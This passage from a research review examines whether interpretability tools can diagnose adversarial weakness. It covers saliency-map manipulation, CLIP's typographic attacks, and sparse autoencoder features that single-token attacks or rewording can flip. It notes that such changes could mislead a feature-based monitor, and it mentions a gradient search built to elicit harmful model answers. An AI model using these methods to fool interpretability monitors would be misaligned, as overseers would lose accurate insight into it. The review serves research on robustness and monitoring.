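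The factors of four and eight are rough. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, which roughly double at each step from 512 to 16,000 edges, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to eight at 90% and from about four to 16 at 95%. The ordinary model reached 89% with 2,000 edges, and one more percentage point would have halved the factor at 90%. The robust model reached 97% with 2,000 edges but fell to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the ordinary one 16,000, a factor of only two.

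The direction of the result is better supported than its size. All four robust models that passed the checks needed fewer edges than the ordinary model at 90% and 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on a different collection of text, the robust model also needed fewer edges at both levels. It needed fewer at 70% too, so the disadvantage seen there in the first comparison is less certain.

The results come from one small model, one task with matched performance and one method for finding circuits. On a second task, choosing a later year, robust training weakened the behaviour, so smaller circuits there could reflect a weaker skill. The attacks changed the numbers that represent each token, which nobody can do by typing text. A circuit of 2,000 edges shows where a computation happens, but not what those edges do.

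Across the seven models, autoencoder error generally fell as robustness rose, but the circuit size at 85% faithfulness was 1,000 edges in every model except one, where it was 2,000. How well a model's activations decomposed therefore didn't predict how much of the network was needed to reproduce the behaviour at that level. Elimadi didn't test whether the robust models had more recognisable gradients, and the image studies that found such gradients didn't measure circuits.

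## Whether explanation methods can diagnose the weakness

According to the missing-diagnosis explanation, adversarial examples persist because nobody has found out what goes wrong inside the network. Besides describing the failure accurately, a diagnosis should let researchers predict which inputs will fail before they run an attack, locate the part of the computation responsible, and remove the cause without creating another weakness. Räuker and colleagues similarly want interpretability tools to find faults that test sets miss and help engineers fix them, but they called the state of the field "largely unproductive".

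Some very simple models meet all these conditions. In the two-spheres task, the 500 coefficients of Gilmer and colleagues' most readable network show every vulnerable direction, and more training data repairs the network. An image classifier has no such short list, so researchers look for faults among its features instead.

### Failures found by inspection

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found several faults in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, by drawing maps of its layers. They ran a million training images through the network and recorded one layer's activations at a random position in each. They then used a standard method for flattening high-dimensional data to place similar activations close together on a plane. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and synthesised a small picture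 that would produce each average. They also used gradients to estimate which class each cell supported most.

A map restricted to two classes shows what the network uses to distinguish them. One picture on the shark side of the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark" resembled the red stitching of a baseball. Carter and colleagues inferred that a single detector responded both to stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

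They then tested sets of ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs each. The patches produced the intended wrong answer for about two images in five, or half when each patch used its most effective corner and size. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that patches optimised by computer work far more reliably, that some pairs of classes revealed no usable patch, and that they tested only one network. Still, people worked out these patches from the map before attacking anything.

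Inspecting neurons also exposed a fault in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons that respond to one idea in several forms, such as a photograph of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI, where the team worked, describes another neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding that string to a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The paper also includes a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

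Here too the prediction came before the attack. According to the credits in Goh and colleagues' paper, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed attacking it with text after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks worked.

*Dyslexify* later used this finding to partly repair the weakness, by identifying and switching off a set of attention heads that carry the effect of written text through CLIP. This improved performance by up to 22.06% on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text in the pictures, and lowered accuracy on the ordinary version by less than 1%. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), reported an improvement of up to 19.6%. The method needs no retraining, but it weakens CLIP's ability to use text, so it suits only applications where manipulation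 is a greater risk than losing some of that ability.

The diagnosis also helps explain failures in other models. *SCAM* (2025) reports that misleading text significantly lowers the accuracy of many vision-language models. The LLaVA family, which joins a vision encoder to a language model, inherits the weakness from the encoder, although a larger language model can reduce it.

### From visible patches to small perturbations

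Adding a baseball or a written word to a picture changes part of it far more than the usual budgets allow, and anyone can see the change. People could guess that these attacks would work because they recognised the features. A perturbation within 8/255 usually looks like static, so a list of recognisable features is little help in predicting its effect.

Activation atlases are also limited because they average the activations that ordinary photographs produce, and an attack may produce activations that no photograph does. Carter and colleagues note that the atlases are little help in thinking about new combinations of directions, which an attacker would exploit if features overlap. Looking at single neurons can also miss what a network has learned. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city and suspects that a direction or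 some more complicated structure encodes it.

Räuker and colleagues cite studies of attacks that, like the baseball patch, exploited neurons that respond to several unrelated things. They also cite work that identifies the kinds of neurons that adversarial examples exploit. That work starts from successful attacks, so it can help identify a cause but doesn't predict the failure. Researchers who have predicted small perturbations from the arrangement of features, such as Stevinson and colleagues, already knew what the features were.

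### Attacks on saliency maps

Saliency maps seem better suited to small perturbations, since many of them use the same input gradient as the attacker. But an attacker can change the map as well as the label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for perturbations that changed the map as much as possible while the label stayed the same:

maximise over δ: D( I(x), I(x + δ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label

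Here I(x) is the saliency map of image x, and D measures the difference between two maps. To follow the gradient of D, the attacker needs to know how the map changes with the pixels. In a ReLU network, the network's gradient is constant within each linear piece, so this rate of change is zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the perturbations on a copy of the network with smoothed units and then applied them to the original network.

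"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested attacks on explanation maps using 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had classified correctly. The maps were plain gradients and two more elaborate kinds, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compare the image with a reference image. With ε at eight brightness steps, the highlighted area moved to parts of the picture that a person would not consider important, while the network's confidence didn't change significantly. In one example, the map for a trailer truck shifted to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack.

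Even random noise of the same size as the deliberate attacks left less than 30% of a saliency map's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps would share only about 2%, since a typical ImageNet input has about 50,000 pixels. This measure exaggerates the damage, because the noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps, while the deliberate attacks did move the highlighted area.

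Explanations that point to training examples failed in the same way. Ghorbani and colleagues applied influence functions to a classifier of roses and sunflowers. These functions estimate how much each training image contributed to an answer. After a one-step attack with ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. If h(x) is the map, t the target map and g(x) the network's output, they looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

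‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The second term, weighted by γ, keeps the network's output almost constant. The experiment used 100 images for each of six kinds of explanation map on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. A photograph of a dog could be altered to produce the explanation map of a cat while still looking like the same photograph. None of the predicted labels changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

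### Curvature and the gradient

To explain this, Dombrowski and colleagues considered all the images for which the network gives its chosen class the same score. These images form a surface in pixel space, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but if the surface bends, the gradient turns. For networks with smooth units, they proved that

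‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(x, x′)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby, and d is the distance along the surface. On a circle with a radius of 0.1, for example, the curvature is 10, and moving 0.05 along it turns the perpendicular by about 29 degrees. On a circle with a radius of 10, the same move turns it by only 0.3 degrees.

A ReLU network's surfaces have kinks, where the curvature is unbounded. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore computed the explanation map on a copy of the network that replaces each ReLU with the smooth function (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)). Lowering β reduces the maximum curvature. With β near 1, the maps for manipulated images roughly matched the original maps, and the smoothed maps were much harder to manipulate even when the attacker targeted them directly.

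A smoothed map describes a smoother network than the one that makes the decisions. That may be good enough for a doctor who wants to know which region of a scan mattered, but it is less useful for finding adversarial examples, which may depend on the sharp bends that smoothing removes.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the fragility of maps partly to the number of pixels. In their simplest example, the score is g(w · x), where g is a curved function, and a perturbation along sign(w) changes the gradient by an amount that grows with the sum of the absolute weights. But the perturbation multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so the map keeps its pattern after the rescaling they used in their experiments. The curvature argument correctly predicts this, because the surfaces of equal score are flat in this example.

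A stable explanation is not evidence that a classifier is robust. A linear classifier has flat decision surfaces, and perturbing the input doesn't change its gradient, so explanations based on that gradient are stable. Yet FGSM made the logistic regression of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassify 99% of its test digits.

A model's developer can manipulate its explanation maps without changing the input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from differential geometry to show this. Under this theorem, a function defined only on a thin region, such as the data manifold, can be extended to the rest of the space with any chosen derivatives at right angles to the region. So two networks can agree on every realistic image and still have very different gradient maps.

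This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know why a photograph received its label. It matters less for diagnosing adversarial weakness, because the two networks do respond differently to small changes that lead off the manifold, and their gradients correctly reflect that difference.

### Small changes to text and sparse autoencoders

Researchers label the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with concepts, so they could use it to identify an internal cause, which they can't do with a saliency map. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a small change to the input alters the reported concepts. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 language models, they replaced or added a single token in short texts. They chose the new token with a gradient-guided search originally designed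 to make language models give harmful answers.

In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, one new token reduced the overlap between the most active latents before and after the change to 20–30%. A targeted attack nearly doubled the overlap with the latents of an unrelated text. The attacks could also switch more than 60% of individually selected latents on or off, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. They consistently failed to activate the latents with the lowest values, many of which probably never respond to anything.

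Li and colleagues then checked whether the language model's own activations had changed as much. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each detect one concept directly from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful or a review is positive. After the attacks, the probes missed the concept only 0 to 4.5 percentage points more often than before. Li and colleagues conclude that the model still represented much the same content and that the SAE was the fragile part.

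The probes covered only one broad concept per collection of texts, and a request can remain harmful while its subject changes. Some of the news headlines had only five tokens, so replacing one could alter much of the meaning. Li and colleagues read the models' own summaries of some altered texts and rarely found the new token reflected in them. When they replaced one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the most active latents stayed the same, and none of the individually selected latents switched on or off. Li and colleagues suggest using the attacks to filter out unreliable latents, and don't treat their results as grounds for rejecting SAEs.

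Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that ordinary rewording produced similar changes in five families of language model. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If two sets of 20 share ten features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average over layers for SAEs.

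| Model | One synonym | Synonyms for all content words | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Such changes could mislead someone who monitors a model through its features. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the strongest features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. An index of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stayed the same after a complete rephrasing. Ladner and Althoff's statement that almost all the dominant features change describes the worst cases.

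### Whether the features mean what their labels suggest

A stable feature could still have a misleading label. Researchers often have a language model describe a latent, then measure how well the description predicts when the latent is active. Ladner and Althoff cite a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs fitted to language models with random weights scored about as well as SAEs fitted to trained models. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that the latents reflect anything the model has learned. Ladner and Althoff also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different features, so an auditor's list of concepts would depend partly on which SAE the auditor trained.

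*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of score to images. A captioning model describes each image patch in words. A language model then guesses what a latent responds to from five images that strongly activate it, and predicts the latent's activity on ten others. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Across 27 combinations of SAE, image encoder and data set, the SAEs captured between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations, but their average scores were only 0.02 to 0.43.

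A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct accurately without having readable latents, so lower SAE error is weaker evidence of greater interpretability, including in robustly trained networks. The other standard measures of SAE quality mostly did not agree with one another or with the new score.

Some evidence suggests that the score reflects human judgement. In a small survey of only two latents, it correlated at 0.62 with the scores people achieved, with a wide confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. The low scores may also be partly due to the method, because captions can lose visual information and the language model's explanations mostly used generic terms. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found SAE features easier to interpret than single neurons, and their own SAEs' scores compare well with earlier scores for text SAEs.

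Better training may remove some of the faults. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." while training SAEs on two language models. They wanted to break up accidental associations between words that often appear together. Such associations can, for instance, make a latent for words starting with S respond only to short ones.

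The change reduced this fault in most settings. On eight data sets that differed from the training data, it also improved the accuracy of probes on SAE latents, by 1.48% for one model and 2.4% for the other. Probes on raw activations still did better. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested robustness to new kinds of text, not to deliberate attacks.

### Formal bounds on faithfulness

Stability alone is a poor goal for an SAE. As Ladner and Althoff point out, one that always reported the same features would be perfectly stable and useless. They therefore measured how far an SAE can depart from the model it describes. They did the same for transcoders, which imitate the computation of one block of the model instead of copying its activations. Let M be the original computation and R its replacement. R is δ-equivalent to M if

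‖M(h) − R(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the region H

For an SAE, M(h) is h. The region H contains the activations that reworded versions of a sentence produce and everything between them. An attack that finds a large error gives a lower limit on the smallest valid δ, and a verifier, a program that bounds a network's output over a whole region, gives an upper limit.

In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers. Because the lower limit comes from errors that actually occur, the rise can't be due only to imprecision in the verifier. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE of GPT-2's sixth layer to reduce its error over whole regions. This lowered the verified upper limit by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. Even so, they could prove only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive rewording.

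These limits concern what current tools can prove and don't rule out reliable interpretation. They also apply to one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, each block's outputs would have to stay within the region verified for the next block, but for the sixth layer of GPT-2 that region was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff add that even a faithful SAE might have no feature for the behaviour that matters.

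### Inherited fragility

Part of this instability comes from the networks themselves. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity before and after an attack, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of the sentences they tested. A faithful explanation of GPT-2's predictions would have to change in many of those cases too.

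This creates a circular problem for the missing-diagnosis reading. If researchers trust only stable explanations, they may have to make the network robust before they can find out why it was fragile. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) gives an example of this order. Its MNIST networks produced clearer and more stable saliency maps after training on attacks against those maps, with little effect on accuracy.

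For diagnosis, however, an explanation should change when, and only when, the network's computation does. If an attack makes a network call a panda a dog, an explanation that stayed the same would miss the failure. The probe results of Li and colleagues suggest that SAE explanations sometimes change even when the computation doesn't. SAEs do preserve much of an attack's effect. When Stevinson and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with an SAE's reconstructions, most attacked images still fooled the model.

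Researchers can avoid part of the circularity by studying the weights, because an attacker who changes only the input leaves them untouched. The weights of a logistic regression that classifies digits, for example, show the same weakness however an attacker alters the image. *Dyslexify* likewise switches off the same attention heads for every image, so its repair doesn't depend on explaining the attacked image correctly. Researchers have yet to find a comparable set of components responsible for a network's vulnerability to imperceptible perturbations. If those perturbations work by adding up thousands of small overlaps between features, as the superposition account suggests, there may be no small set to switch off.
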